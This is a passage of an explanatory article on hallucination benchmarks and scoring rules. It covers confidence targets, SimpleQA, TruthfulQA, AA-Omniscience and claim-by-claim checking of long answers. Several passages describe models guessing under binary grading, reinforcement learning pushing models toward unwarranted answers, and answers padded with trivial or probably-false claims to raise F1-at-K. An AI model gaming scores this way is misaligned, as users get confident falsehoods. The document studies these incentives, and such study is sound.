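The table also helps explain why they want the target written in the prompt. If the penalty is hidden, a model has to use one policy throughout, and a policy that scores best under one penalty will be beaten under another. Once the target is stated, a single model can score best under all of them. Developers would probably never agree on the ideal penalty, because it would reflect the harm a mistake does, which depends on who is asking and why. Stating the target avoids that argument, since even a somewhat arbitrary target can be fair when the prompt gives every model the rules.

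They also want confidence targets added to benchmarks that people already use, instead of to another hallucination test. In SWE-bench, for example, a model could then decline to submit a repair if its confidence was below the target. They compare hallucination to the habit some models had of opening replies with "Certainly". One small test is enough to get rid of that habit, because dropping the word doesn't lower scores on other tests. But abstaining loses points on nearly all of them, so a developer who does well on one hallucination test does worse elsewhere.

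Ravikumar shows how much a penalty for wrong answers can change a ranking. He took published results for eight models from 2024 on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions, and subtracted 1 point for each wrong answer. GPT-4o, which was second on accuracy with 38.2% right and 60.8% wrong, fell to sixth. It ranked below Claude 3 Haiku, which got only 5.1% right but declined to answer 75.3% of the questions. With a penalty of 2 points, OpenAI's o1-preview fell from first to fifth.

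Every model scored below zero at both penalties, so a program that always replied "I don't know" would have come first. That ranking makes sense if errors are that harmful, but it makes the leaderboard useless. Ravikumar's solution is to publish scores over a range of penalties, so that readers can see the penalty at which each model stops being worth consulting. A model scores above zero exactly when its accuracy on the questions it answers is above the target, and the highest accuracy among the eight models was 47%. The models weren't told about these penalties when they took the test, so the results can't show how they would have behaved if they had been.

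Penalties also magnify mistakes in the answer key. Suppose the key is wrong on 6 of 100 questions, roughly the rate of faulty questions in MMLU, and a model gives the true answer every time. Under binary grading it scores 94. With a target of 0.9, each answer marked wrong loses 9 points, so the model scores 94 − 6 × 9 = 40, while a model that matches the key, errors included, scores 100. Ravikumar therefore treats accurate answer keys as a precondition for the reform.

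### Errors that begin before any test

Scoring rules don't explain why a model produces false statements in the first place. In pretraining, the first and longest stage of training, a model learns to imitate a very large collection of text. Kalai and colleagues prove that this would lead to some false statements even if everything in the collection were true. Their proof uses the model as a classifier that sorts statements into valid and invalid, and shows that the model's rate of false output is at least about twice the classifier's error rate, less some correction terms. The classifier rarely gets spelling wrong because spelling follows patterns, but birthdays follow none, so a model can only memorise them. If 20% of the birthday facts in the training text appear exactly once, the theory predicts that the model will hallucinate on at least about 20% of birthdays after pretraining. This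 estimate is based on Alan Turing's method of using the share of items seen only once in a sample to judge how much of the population the sample missed. It assumes that the model's probabilities fit its training data well, so it doesn't apply to a model that always replies "I don't know".

### How a scoring rule could reach the model

Later training stages should remove many of these errors, but many remain, and Kalai and colleagues blame benchmarks. But a leaderboard scores a finished model, so its scoring rule can affect training only through what developers do. Ravikumar distinguishes two ways this can happen.

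Benchmark scoring can directly influence a model through reinforcement learning. The model tries many answers and a program rewards the good ones, which makes similar answers more likely in future. Developers can train a model this way on benchmark-style questions, using the benchmark's own marking rule to set the reward. GSM8K's rule gives no credit to a response without the right number, so training on it never rewards "I don't know" and pushes the model towards always giving a number.

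The other route is selection, in which developers compare versions of a model and choose which to release based partly on benchmark scores. If a version that guesses scores higher, it is more likely to be released, even if nobody intended to reward guessing.

Some experimental evidence supports the direct route. Ravikumar cites work by Yin and colleagues, in which reinforcement learning on GSM8K made models more likely to call software tools that weren't available, although the maths problems involved no tools. He also cites AbstentionBench, where training for reasoning reduced abstention by 24% on average across 20 datasets, though that average comes from only two pairs of models. Kalai and colleagues reprint an older OpenAI chart in which GPT-4 was well calibrated on multiple-choice questions after pretraining and less so after reinforcement learning. All three results fit the theory, but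 none isolates the effect of the scoring rule from everything else that changes during reinforcement learning.

The evidence for selection is weaker. Kalai and colleagues infer it from how benchmarks work and don't examine any developer's decisions. The inference is reasonable because developers advertise these scores, but it doesn't show how much of the problem comes from selection.

Developers can also resist the incentive to guess. Ravikumar regards this as the strongest objection to his own position, noting that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have all made their models better at abstaining through training for honesty, while the main benchmarks stayed the same. On SimpleQA, GPT-4o-mini declined 0.9% of the questions and Claude 3 Haiku declined 75.3%, although their developers faced the same leaderboards.

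Ravikumar replies that honesty training works where a model can detect its uncertainty, and he conjectures that it fails where the model is confident but wrong. He says he would stop calling benchmark reform a prerequisite if such training alone brought errors below 10% on a suitable test with unanswerable questions. But confident errors also limit penalties, because a model that is 95% confident in a false answer will still give it when the confidence target is 0.9. Penalties during training might make the model less confident in such answers, whereas adding them to the test of a finished model changes only its score.

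### The case that the architecture is to blame

Ackermann and Emanuilov (2025), in *Incentives or Ontology?*, reject the whole explanation. They argue that hallucination follows from the transformer, the neural network design behind most language models. A transformer predicts the next piece of text from statistical patterns in its training data. They say that because it has no contact with the world, it can't detect that a fact is missing and fills the gap with something that sounds right. A low probability for a word means that the training text offered little precedent for it, which they distinguish from the model being aware of its ignorance. They conclude that rewards can change a model's writing style but can't give it a basis for deciding when to abstain.

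They offer their own "Licensing Oracle" as evidence. This is a separate program that checks a model's claims against a structured store of facts and forces the model to abstain when a claim fails the check. They report that it prevented every false answer in their tests across several subjects.

Kalai and colleagues agree that errors after pretraining are unavoidable for a model that fits its training text well, and their proof doesn't assume a transformer. They also describe a system that never hallucinates because it answers only from a database of questions and answers and a calculator, and says "I don't know" to everything else. The Licensing Oracle works similarly. Its success is good evidence that checking claims against reliable facts prevents errors, but a test of an external checker can't show that changing the rewards would fail.

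The disagreement is over whether anything inside the model tracks its chance of being wrong. Ackermann and Emanuilov accept that a model can learn to write "I don't know" as one more pattern of words. This is useful only if the model writes it mostly when it would otherwise be wrong, and there is evidence that it can. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) grouped the answers of one model, Qwen 80B, by confidence and compared the groups' error rates. Groups with higher confidence had fewer errors, with a correlation of −0.83, though averages over groups usually correlate more strongly than single answers would. When the model was allowed to abstain and was given no threshold, it became more likely to abstain than to answer once its confidence fell below about 67.5%. Penalizing wrong answers depends on this kind of signal, whether or not it counts as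 self-knowledge.

*On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (Mohsin, Umer and colleagues, 2025) lists binary grading as one of four sources of hallucination, but argues mathematically that some hallucination is inevitable however models are graded. One of its proofs uses the fact that no program can correctly decide, for every other program, whether it will eventually stop (the halting problem). Any model that tries must therefore be wrong infinitely often. But the proof assumes a model that can only answer yes or no. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate*, a summary of the Kalai paper, says that accuracy will never reach 100% because some questions have no available answer, but that hallucinations are avoidable because a model can abstain. This is logically correct, though a model that abstains often enough to avoid every error may not be much use.

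Models also get things wrong when they have the relevant facts. In *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Hu, Tong and colleagues (2026) wrote 2,925 questions about scientists. Each question gives a description that fits two similar people, then adds one fact that rules out one of them. When models chose between the two names, error rates ranged from 2.5% to 37.2% across eight model set-ups. Models made many of these errors even though they answered correctly when asked about the same facts separately.

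A second set of 500 questions tested everyday choices. In a similar example, the model has to say whether to walk or drive to a car wash 50 metres away. Many models recommend walking, presumably because people usually walk short distances, even though the car has to be there for the wash. On the everyday set, Gemini was wrong 3.6% of the time and DeepSeek 36.4%. A confidence target would prevent these errors only if the models doubted their answers. Hu and colleagues attribute the errors to strong associations, which could easily make a model confident.

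### Experiments with thresholds and penalties

The easiest way to make a model abstain more often is to change the prompt. Şenol (2026) tried this in *When Should LLMs Abstain?* with eleven models, from small open ones to GPT-5.5. The models were given 817 multiple-choice questions from TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions. In the main version of the prompt, the model first lists the information it needs to answer the question, then scores its confidence in each item. It answers only if the average score reaches a threshold. For comparison, the same models reasoned step by step and had to choose an option every time.

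| Average over eleven models | Had to answer | Threshold of 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| Right, as a share of all questions | 86.9% | 78.7% |
| Wrong, as a share of all questions | 13.1% | 8.9% |
| Abstained | 0% | 12.3% |

Wrong answers fell by about a third, with all eleven models giving fewer. But right answers also fell, by 8.2 percentage points, compared with 4.2 points for wrong ones. The trade is worthwhile only if a wrong answer loses at least about twice as many points as a right answer earns, which corresponds to a confidence target of roughly two-thirds. With a penalty of 1, forced answering still scores higher, at 73.8 points to 69.8. With a penalty of 3, the cautious method scores higher, at 52.0 to 47.6. Part of the drop in wrong answers may also come from the marking, because Şenol counted badly formatted replies as wrong when the model had to answer, and these made up 0.6% of the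 total.

The threshold gave only coarse control over how many questions the models answered. Raising it from 0.5 to 0.8 reduced the share answered by less than one percentage point, from 94.5% to 93.7%, but raising it again to 0.9 cut the share to 87.6%. The models probably gave most items very high scores, so the lower thresholds rarely stopped an answer. These results suggest that Şenol is right not to treat the scores as true probabilities.

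*Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* also put thresholds in the instructions. Qwen 80B used both its own confidence and the stated threshold, but weighted its confidence about one and a half times as heavily. A model with perfect behavioural calibration would weight them equally, because its decision should depend only on which is higher. Prompting alone therefore produces some of the desired behaviour, and training may be needed for the rest.

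Several groups have tried to train models to behave this way. *Mitigating LLM Hallucination via Behaviorally Calibrated Reinforcement Learning* (2025) uses maths problems with a prompt very close to the one Kalai and colleagues proposed. The prompt gives the confidence target t, the exact penalty, t/(1 − t), and instructions for abstaining. The reward function counts responses that run far past the length limit as abstentions.

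In October 2026, a team from ByteDance and two universities published *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets*. They point out that most earlier methods train a model with one fixed penalty, which gives it one fixed level of caution. In their method, RLEC, the user states a target accuracy in the prompt, and the model chooses which questions to answer, aiming to get at least that share of its answers right. This goal is slightly looser than the rule Kalai and colleagues proposed, because answers that are very likely to be right can make up for a few doubtful ones.

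The RLEC paper claims to be the first to successfully train a single model to follow such targets. If so, it took the field about a year to train a model that follows the formula. Part of the difficulty may be the size of the penalties. At a target of 0.9 one mistake cancels nine right answers, and at 0.99 it cancels 99, so a few errors can outweigh everything else the model is learning. Developers can rescale the rewards without changing when the model should answer. For example, awarding 1 − t for a right answer and deducting t for a wrong one gives an expected score of p − t, which is still positive only when p is above t. RLEC also uses a family of rewards that preserves this condition, and it adjusts the rewards over time to keep training stable.

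A model that reliably followed stated confidence targets would weaken one part of the argument against existing benchmarks. Its developer could set the target to zero for an ordinary leaderboard, so that the model guessed whenever it was unsure without losing rank, and then set a higher target for customers. The leaderboard score would then measure the model at a setting its customers don't use.

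## Testing short factual answers

Some benchmarks test only factual knowledge. The model gives a short answer to a short question, and a grader compares it with a reference answer. Unlike most exams and coding tests, the newer factual benchmarks also count "I don't know" separately from a wrong answer. Three of the best-known factual benchmarks are TruthfulQA, SimpleQA and AA-Omniscience.

### TruthfulQA and popular false beliefs

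Stephanie Lin, Jacob Hilton and Owain Evans published TruthfulQA in 2021. It has 817 questions in 38 categories, such as health, law and conspiracy theories, and most of them have a false answer that many people believe. One question is whether coughing can stop a heart attack. The answer from GPT-3, then OpenAI's leading model, was that it can help, which is a common internet myth.

Lin, Hilton and Evans suspected that a model trained to imitate human writing would also imitate human misconceptions. To find examples, they wrote questions, tried them on GPT-3 and threw out the ones it reliably got right, which left 437. They then used what they had learned to write another 380 questions without testing them first.

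TruthfulQA counted an answer as truthful if it asserted nothing false, so a model could have scored 100% for truthfulness by replying "I have no comment" to every question. It therefore also measured whether each answer was informative. In its best set-up, GPT-3 was truthful on 58% of the questions but both truthful and informative on only 21%, so well over half of its truthful answers were uninformative. A human participant was truthful on 94% and both truthful and informative on 87%.

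The larger models were generally less truthful than the smaller ones. In one family, the largest model was 17% less truthful than a far smaller one. This was surprising because bigger models did better on almost every other test. Lin, Hilton and Evans concluded that the bigger models had learned the misconceptions better. However, the finding applies to models trained only to imitate text, and developers now give their models a lot more training before release.

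TruthfulQA is much less informative today, partly because of how people use it. Marking free answers takes human raters or a model trained to imitate them, so many developers used the multiple-choice version instead. That version is easier because the true answer is among the options, whereas a user who asks about heart attacks doesn't give the model any options. The options also contained clues to the right answer. In *Gaming TruthfulQA* (2025), Turner and Kurzeja hid the questions and still got 79.6% right by applying a few simple rules to the options. Two of the benchmark's creators then helped publish a revised version with two options per question.

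The other problem is contamination, because the questions and answers have been on the public web since 2021 and newer models may have been trained on them. Even a model that wasn't trained on the benchmark was probably trained on many articles debunking the same famous myths. A high score, such as the 86.9% average in Şenol's experiment, therefore can't show whether a model avoids false beliefs in general or has only learned which ones the benchmark covers.

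### SimpleQA and its three outcomes

OpenAI released SimpleQA in 2024, and Jason Wei and colleagues describe it in *Measuring Short-Form Factuality in Large Language Models*. Its 4,326 questions ask about obscure facts rather than common misconceptions, such as who received a particular engineering award in 2010. A model is unlikely to have learned a popular wrong answer to such a question, so the test mostly measures whether the model can recall the fact and whether it declines to answer when it can't.

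Each question had to have a single answer that nobody could reasonably dispute and that wouldn't change over time. The writers also looked for questions that OpenAI's GPT-4 models sometimes got wrong. A second person then answered each question without seeing the first person's answer, and OpenAI kept the question only if the two matched. Finally, a third person answered a random 1,000 of these questions and gave the same answer as the key 94.4% of the time. After looking into the disagreements, Wei and colleagues estimated that about 3% of the questions were faulty or had a wrong answer in the key.

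A judge model grades each response as correct, incorrect or not attempted. For example, if the question is which Dutch footballer scored from open play against Argentina at the 2022 World Cup, "Wout Weghorst" is correct, "Virgil van Dijk" is incorrect, and "I don't know" is not attempted. A response that names both players is marked incorrect because half of it is false.

Three outcomes give more information than a single accuracy figure, but leaderboards want one number to rank by. Wei and colleagues suggest an F-score, which combines the share of all questions that the model gets right with the share of its attempts that are right. If a model attempts m of n questions and gets c right, the F-score works out as

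F = 2c / (n + m)

The F-score still rewards a fair amount of guessing. An extra attempt with probability p of being right adds 2p to the numerator on average and 1 to the denominator, so the score rises whenever p is greater than F/2. GPT-4o's F-score was about 38%, so any guess with a better than 19% chance of being right would have raised its score on average.

The F-score and a penalty for errors can rank two models in opposite orders. Ravikumar's 1-point penalty put the cautious Claude 3 Haiku above GPT-4o, but Haiku's F-score is only about 8%, far below GPT-4o's. Wei and colleagues also discuss an explicit penalty for wrong answers, which AA-Omniscience later adopted.

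In 2025, Haas, Yona and colleagues at Google published SimpleQA Verified, a cleaned-up set of 1,000 questions from SimpleQA. They had found that the original contained wrong answers, near-duplicate questions and an uneven mix of topics, and that about a third of its answers were dates. They removed duplicates, rebalanced the topics, rechecked sources that disagreed, and allowed a margin of error for some numerical answers. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro came first on the new set with an F-score of 55.6. Google has an interest in that result, but the corrections apply to every model.

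Web search changes what SimpleQA measures. OpenAI reported in March 2025 that a version of GPT-4o with search scored 90% on the test, compared with 38% for GPT-4o from memory. Each question was chosen because a web page answers it, so a model that can search only has to find the page and read it correctly. This skill is useful and probably closer to how people use chatbots now, but it is different from recalling facts. Listing the two scores together makes the searching model look much more knowledgeable than it is. The search may also find a copy of the benchmark with its answers.

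SimpleQA Verified is meant for models without search. Google DeepMind (2025) uses separate sets of questions to test memory and search in its FACTS suite.

### How AA-Omniscience builds and marks its questions

Artificial Analysis, the company that ranks AI models, released AA-Omniscience in November 2025. The original version had 6,000 questions on 42 topics in six domains: business; law; health; software engineering; the humanities and social sciences; and science, engineering and mathematics. Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025) write in *AA-Omniscience* that they chose these domains partly because the domains account for 44% of US wages, and partly because people who work in them need exact facts.

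A language model agent writes the questions from facts in official documentation and other well-recognised sources, then revises or deletes the weak ones. For example, it first asked which case dealt with remoteness of damage in contract law. Many cases do, so it narrowed the question to a Privy Council case decided in 2020. It deleted a question about the date on which the Python 3.13 documentation was last modified, because that question did not test a model's knowledge of Python.

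Because agents write the questions and people only review them, adding new topics and replacing old questions takes little work. But an agent can misread its source. The builders also tried each question on models from several laboratories to keep the set hard, and as with Humanity's Last Exam, this kind of filter tends to keep questions whose answer key is wrong.

The models answer without search or other tools. Jackson and colleagues defend this by arguing that a model needs some knowledge of a subject before it can search well. If it doesn't recognise an acronym, for example, it may look up the wrong thing. The instructions tell the model to answer only if it is confident and state that declining is better than being wrong.

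A judge model then sorts the answers into four groups. Jackson and colleagues give an example question about the heating value of coal coke, to be answered in million Btu per short ton to one decimal place.

| Response | Mark | Effect on the net score |
|---|---|---|
| 24.8 | Correct | +1 |
| 25 | Partially correct | 0 |
| 28.0 | Incorrect | −1 |
| "I'm not certain" | Not attempted | 0 |

The partial mark means that a vague answer is not penalized, so a model can safely leave out a decimal place it is likely to get wrong. The mark does seem fair when a model has rounded its answer.

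The net score is the percentage right minus the percentage wrong, and ranges from −100 to 100. This is the scoring rule described earlier, with a confidence target of 0.5. At launch, Artificial Analysis (2025) justified the penalty for wrong answers by arguing that an attempt at a new software feature can be useful even if it might not work, whereas a model should never make up a fact.

However, the instructions don't specify how confident a model must be to answer, while the scoring rewards any answer that is more likely right than wrong. A cautious model might treat "confident" as meaning 90% sure and decline questions it has a 70% chance of answering correctly, losing points for following the instructions closely. Stating the penalty for wrong answers in the prompt, as Kalai and colleagues propose, would fix this.

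At launch, only three of the 36 models had a net score above zero. Anthropic's Claude 4.1 Opus came first with 4.8, which means it gave almost as many wrong answers as right ones. A program that declined every question would have scored 0 and come fourth. Jackson and colleagues acknowledge this but consider such behavior rare, because the most cautious model still attempted 42% of the questions and the next most cautious attempted 65%.

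### What changed in version 1.1

Artificial Analysis replaced the test with version 1.1 in October 2026. According to the company's *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*, the new version has 3,000 questions. The company removed the 600 questions it had published and those that had become too easy, added new ones, and corrected others that were ambiguous or wrong. The judge model is now OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna instead of Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash.

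Scores from version 1 shouldn't be compared with scores from version 1.1. Version 1.1 dropped the easy questions, so most models score lower on it, and a reader who mixed the two could mistake this for a decline. The rankings differ too. In a September 2026 copy of the old table, Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience*, GPT-6 Astra led with 44 and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had 43. On the new version, Fable 5.1 has 46 and no setting of Astra scores higher. This could happen without a change in either model, because Astra's one-point lead was small.

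The company publishes some of the new questions and keeps the rest private, which helps detect contamination. If models start to do much better on the published questions, the models have probably seen them in training. When version 1.1 came out, the scores of 86 models on the two sets had a correlation of 0.991 and an average difference of 0.2 points. The published questions were new then, so these figures mainly provide a baseline for later checks.

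### Fable 5.1 against Gemini 4 Carbon

AA-Omniscience reports a hallucination rate as well as accuracy and the net score. The hallucination rate is the number of wrong answers divided by the number of questions that the model didn't answer correctly, which includes partial answers and abstentions. If A is accuracy and H is the hallucination rate, the share of questions not answered correctly is 1 − A, so the share answered wrongly is H × (1 − A). That gives

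net score = A − H × (1 − A)

with the result multiplied by 100.

As of 1 November 2026, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon had the highest net score, 54, in Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* table. Claude Opus 5.5 had 48 and Claude Fable 5.1 had 46. Fable 5.1 had the highest accuracy, 68%.

For every 100 questions, Fable 5.1 got 68 right and had a net score of 46. The net score is the number of right answers minus the number of wrong ones, so the model got 68 − 46 = 22 wrong. The other 10 were abstentions or partial answers. Fable 5.1 therefore gave wrong answers to 22 of the 32 questions it didn't get right, a hallucination rate of about 69%.

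For Carbon, Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026) gives an accuracy of 58% and a hallucination rate of 11%. It missed 42 questions out of 100, and 11% of 42 is about 5 wrong answers, which leaves 37 that it declined or answered partially. (58 minus 5 is 53 and not the published 54 because all these figures are rounded.)

The table also includes two other models. The figures for Opus 5.5 are calculated from its net score and its 50% hallucination rate. Those for Gemini 4 Argon, an earlier Google model, are calculated from its 48% accuracy and its 4% hallucination rate.

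| Per 100 questions | Right | Wrong | Declined or partial | Hallucination rate | Net score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 58 | 5 | 37 | 11% | 54 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 65 | 17 | 17 | 50% | 48 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 68 | 22 | 10 | 69% | 46 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 48 | 2 | 50 | 4% | 46 |

Fable 5.1 and Argon reach the same net score in different ways. Fable 5.1 answers nearly everything and gets about one answer in four wrong. Argon answers about half of the questions and is almost always right when it does. A lawyer who will look up anything the model declines to answer would probably want Argon, while someone playing along with a quiz show would want Fable 5.1.

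Fable 5.1 gives 10 more right answers than Carbon and about 17 more wrong ones. Whether that is a good trade depends on how bad a wrong answer is. With a penalty of k points for each error, the two score the same when

68 − 22k = 58 − 4.6k

which gives a k of about 0.6. If an error does less harm than that, relative to the value of a right answer, Fable 5.1 is the better choice. Expressed as a confidence target, this is a little over a third. With a penalty of 3 points, Carbon would score 44 and Fable 5.1 only 2. If the confidence target is above about 0.8, Argon does better than both. As in Ravikumar's re-scoring, the models weren't told about these penalties, but the sums show that the net score ranks models for one particular attitude to risk.

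Some of the gaps between models are also too small for a test of 3,000 questions to measure reliably. If we treat the questions as a random sample, Fable 5.1's net score has a margin of error of about 3 points either way. Carbon's 8-point lead over Fable 5.1 is too large to be due to chance, but the 2-point gap between Opus 5.5 and Fable 5.1 could easily be. Comparing the models question by question would be more precise, because they all answer the same questions.

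The ranking may soon change. By 18 November, Google had released Gemini 4 Neon, and GPT-6.2 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2 held the top two places on Artificial Analysis' general Intelligence Index (Artificial Analysis, *Google continues to accelerate its release cadence with Gemini 4 Neon*, 2026). A high place on the general index doesn't guarantee a high net score, and on 1 November the four models above ranked differently on accuracy than on net score.

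### Why the hallucination rate misleads by itself

Suppose a model gets 60 questions right and 4 wrong, and declines the other 36. Its hallucination rate is 4 out of the 40 questions it did not get right, or 10%. Its developer then teaches it more facts, and the new version gets 80 right and 4 wrong, and declines 16. The hallucination rate doubles to 4 out of 20, or 20%, even though the model makes no more errors and answers 20 more questions correctly. The net score, which is right answers minus wrong ones, describes the change much better because it rises from 56 to 76.

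The rate rises because knowing more removes questions from the denominator, but not every rise is harmless. Carbon's accuracy is 10 points higher than Argon's, and its hallucination rate is nearly three times as high, at 11% compared with 4%. If Carbon had made only 2 errors per 100 questions, as Argon did, its higher accuracy would have raised the rate to about 5%. The rest of the increase comes from extra wrong answers.

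A model can also have a low hallucination rate and still give mostly wrong answers. In Jackson and colleagues' 2025 results, Claude 4.5 Haiku had an accuracy of 16% and a hallucination rate of 26%, while GPT-5 at its high setting had 39% and 81%. Per 100 questions, Haiku got 16 right and about 22 wrong, and GPT-5 got 39 right and about 49 wrong. Leaving partial answers aside, Haiku was right in 42% of the answers it gave, compared with 44% for GPT-5. Users therefore had no more reason to trust an answer from Haiku, despite its much lower hallucination rate.

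Haiku's advantage was that it more often declined questions it couldn't answer correctly. Jackson and colleagues suggest that models like it suit systems that can pass declined questions to a search tool. The hallucination rate is a reasonable measure of how often a model declines such questions, but people often misread it as the likelihood that a given answer is false.

The extreme case was MiniCPM5-1B, which has about a billion parameters (the adjustable numbers that store what a model has learned), far fewer than leading models. It had the lowest hallucination rate in the September 2026 copy of the version 1 table, at 1%. Out of every 100 questions it failed to answer correctly, it gave a wrong answer to one and declined or partly answered the other 99. The next lowest rate was 12%.

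A model this small can't store many obscure facts, so it almost certainly got few questions right and declined nearly all the others. If its accuracy was 5%, for example, it got 5 of every 100 questions right and about 1 wrong, for a net score of 4. A program that always prints "I don't know" would have an even better hallucination rate, 0%, so anyone who chose a model by that rate alone would end up with one that declines almost every question.

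In November 2025, Artificial Analysis (2025) reported that Gemini 3 Pro Preview had taken first place on both accuracy and the net score, with a hallucination rate of 88%. That rate covers only the questions the model didn't get right. It shows that the model nearly always guessed when it didn't know the answer, but it doesn't measure how often the model didn't know. The model can't have got 88% of all the questions wrong, because the best accuracy before it was 39%, and it must have got more than that right to take first place.

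The news report *Gemini 4 Carbon Hits 4.2% Hallucination Rate* (Voss, 13 November 2026) attributes the 4.2% to a version 1.1 table updated on 7 November, but Artificial Analysis had given Carbon a rate of 11% in October. The two rates may use different denominators. Allowing for rounding, Carbon answered between 4.4% and 4.9% of all questions incorrectly, which is close to 4.2% but doesn't quite match.

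It seems more likely that the report mixed up two Google models. Voss describes the 4.2% as the lowest hallucination rate among models that answer at least 45% of questions correctly. On 1 November, that model was Argon, with a rate of 4%. The company might also have tested Carbon again in the meantime. Until that is clear, the 11% that Artificial Analysis published itself is the better figure to use.

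The same article compares the 4.2% with rates of 3% to 7% for models that summarise documents. Those rates measure grounding, not factual correctness, and have a different denominator, so a lower rate on one test does not show that a model hallucinates less than a model scored on the other.

### Where short-answer tests stop

A short answer usually contains one claim, and the marker checks only that claim, so adding a false sentence may not affect the mark, as in the Jupiter example. Questions that ask for a single name or number leave little room for such additions, but people also ask chatbots for explanations, plans and reports. In these longer answers, a model that knows a hundred isolated facts may still combine them wrongly or invent a detail to fill a gap between two paragraphs.

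The three tests also don't require the model to say where its answer came from. A correct answer with an invented reference would pass, even though a student or lawyer who copied the reference could be penalized.

The questions also avoid facts that change. SimpleQA excludes them because its answer key would go out of date. AA-Omniscience favours recent sources, but fewer than 2% of its original questions were about something that first became known in 2025, the year it came out. Avoiding changeable facts is sensible for a test of memory, but it leaves out questions about the current holder of an office, this year's tax rate or the library's closing time, where a model with outdated knowledge is most likely to be wrong.

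Error rates also depend on how difficult the questions are. SimpleQA and AA-Omniscience both use questions selected because models found them hard, and Artificial Analysis removed the easy ones again for version 1.1. A model that gets 22% of these wrong will make far fewer mistakes on easy questions, such as what the capital of France is. Jackson and colleagues warn against applying their judgements about which models are reliable to other situations or to questions of a different difficulty.

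The choice of subjects also limits the results. AA-Omniscience leaves out most of what people ask about cooking, sport or local services, and the Intelligence Index, to which it contributes, is an English-language suite. In the 2025 results, the top models in AA-Omniscience's six domains came from three laboratories, so a law firm that picked the model with the best overall net score could have missed the best one for law.

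## Checking long answers claim by claim

A long answer can contain dozens of statements, and a few may be false even if the answer is good overall. To find the false ones, evaluators use a language model to split the answer into atomic claims, which are single checkable statements, and then compare each claim with evidence. This method checks the text that most benchmarks ignore, such as the medieval law in the bakery answer.

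### One paragraph, six claims

Suppose a user asks who Marie Curie was, and a model writes:

*Marie Curie was born in Warsaw in 1867 and later studied in Paris. She won the Nobel Prize in Physics in 1903. She won another in 1911, this time in chemistry, for discovering penicillin. Her life is still an inspiration.*

Checking it usually takes six steps.

1. A model splits the text into atomic claims. The first sentence contains three: where Curie was born, when she was born, and where she studied.
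2. The model rewrites each claim so that it makes sense on its own. "She won another in 1911" becomes "Marie Curie won the Nobel Prize in Chemistry in 1911".
3. It discards anything that nobody could check, such as the sentence about inspiration.
4. A program looks for evidence on each remaining claim, either in a fixed source such as Wikipedia or on the web.
5. A judge model compares each claim with the evidence and marks it as supported or unsupported.
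6. A program combines the marks into a score.

Here, six claims remain after the third step, and the evidence supports five of them. The sixth is false, because Curie won the 1911 prize for discovering radium and polonium.

A mistake in an early step can cause errors in later ones. If the paragraph also mentioned Curie's daughter Irène, who won the chemistry prize in 1935, the model might replace "she" with the wrong name. The judge would then mark a true statement as unsupported.

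### From Wikipedia to full documents

Min, Krishna and colleagues made this method popular with *FActScore* (2023). They asked models for short biographies and had people check each claim against Wikipedia, which supported 58% of the claims in ChatGPT's biographies. Human checking was slow and expensive, so they also built an automatic version that looks up Wikipedia passages and has a model check each claim against them.

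*Long-Form Factuality in Large Language Models* (Wei, Yang and colleagues, 2024) extended the method beyond biographies. Its LongFact benchmark has 2,280 prompts on 38 topics that require long answers. Its checking program, SAFE (Search-Augmented Factuality Evaluator), uses Google Search instead of a fixed source. For each claim, a model writes a search query and uses the results to write the next one. After five searches, it labels the claim as supported or not supported by the results.

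FActScore and SAFE work best when nearly every sentence states a fact, but people also ask models for advice, stories and opinions. *VeriScore* (Song, Kim and Iyyer, 2024) therefore extracts only verifiable claims. It uses the surrounding sentences to work out what each claim refers to.

SAFE's main weakness is that it checks claims against only snippets, the few lines of text under each search result. Fan, Delsad and colleagues (2026) explain in *HalluHard* that SAFE can reject a true claim because the supporting passage is further down the page, or accept a false one because an ambiguous line seems to confirm it. Their own program downloads whole web pages and PDFs. It runs up to five rounds of searches, stops early if it has enough evidence, and passes about 1,500 words of the most relevant text to a judge model. If the judge can't decide, a model that can browse the web takes over.

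Benchmarks needed harder questions as well as better checking. Fan and colleagues cite OpenAI figures in which only about 1% of GPT-5 models' claims on LongFact were hallucinations, even without web access. They attribute this partly to LongFact's topics, which are well documented online.

### Precision and coverage

Factual precision is the share of checked claims that the evidence supports. If S claims are supported and N are not,

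precision = S / (S + N)

The Curie paragraph has a precision of 5/6, or 83%. A model could have scored 100% by writing only that Curie was born in Warsaw, so precision alone favors answers that say very little.

Wei and colleagues therefore proposed F1-at-K, which also rewards coverage. The evaluator chooses K, the number of supported claims that a full answer should contain. Coverage, which they call recall, is S/K, up to a maximum of 1. F1-at-K is the harmonic mean of the two:

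F1-at-K = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

With K set to 10, the Curie paragraph has a recall of 5/10 and an F1-at-K of 62.5%. The table compares it with three other possible answers.

| Answer | Supported | Unsupported | Precision | F1-at-K (K = 10) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One true sentence | 1 | 0 | 100% | 18% |
| The Curie paragraph | 5 | 1 | 83% | 63% |
| A version twice as long | 10 | 2 | 83% | 91% |
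| The Curie paragraph plus five trivial truths | 10 | 1 | 91% | 95% |

The last row shows how easily a model could inflate its score. Adding five claims such as "Paris is in France" would raise both precision and coverage without teaching the reader anything. An evaluator can discard irrelevant claims, as SAFE does, but a model can also pad its answer with facts that are relevant but obvious.

Like SimpleQA's F-score, F1-at-K encourages some guessing. When S is no larger than K, it has the same form, 2S / (S + N + K). For the Curie paragraph, adding a claim raises the expected score if the claim has more than a 31% chance (half the current score) of being true, so a model can improve its expected score by including statements that are probably false.

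The choice of K also matters, because a higher K favors models that write longer answers. Wei and colleagues reported results for K = 64 and K = 178, which set very different standards for how much a good answer should contain.

### How errors add up

A small error rate per claim can still mean that most long answers contain an error. If each claim has a probability e of being false and the errors are independent, the chance that an answer with n claims has no errors is

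(1 − e)ⁿ

Suppose 2% of a model's claims are false. An answer with 10 claims is free of error about 82% of the time, one with 50 claims about 36%, and one with 100 about 13%. For 90% of its 50-claim answers to be free of error, the model could get at most about one claim in 475 wrong.

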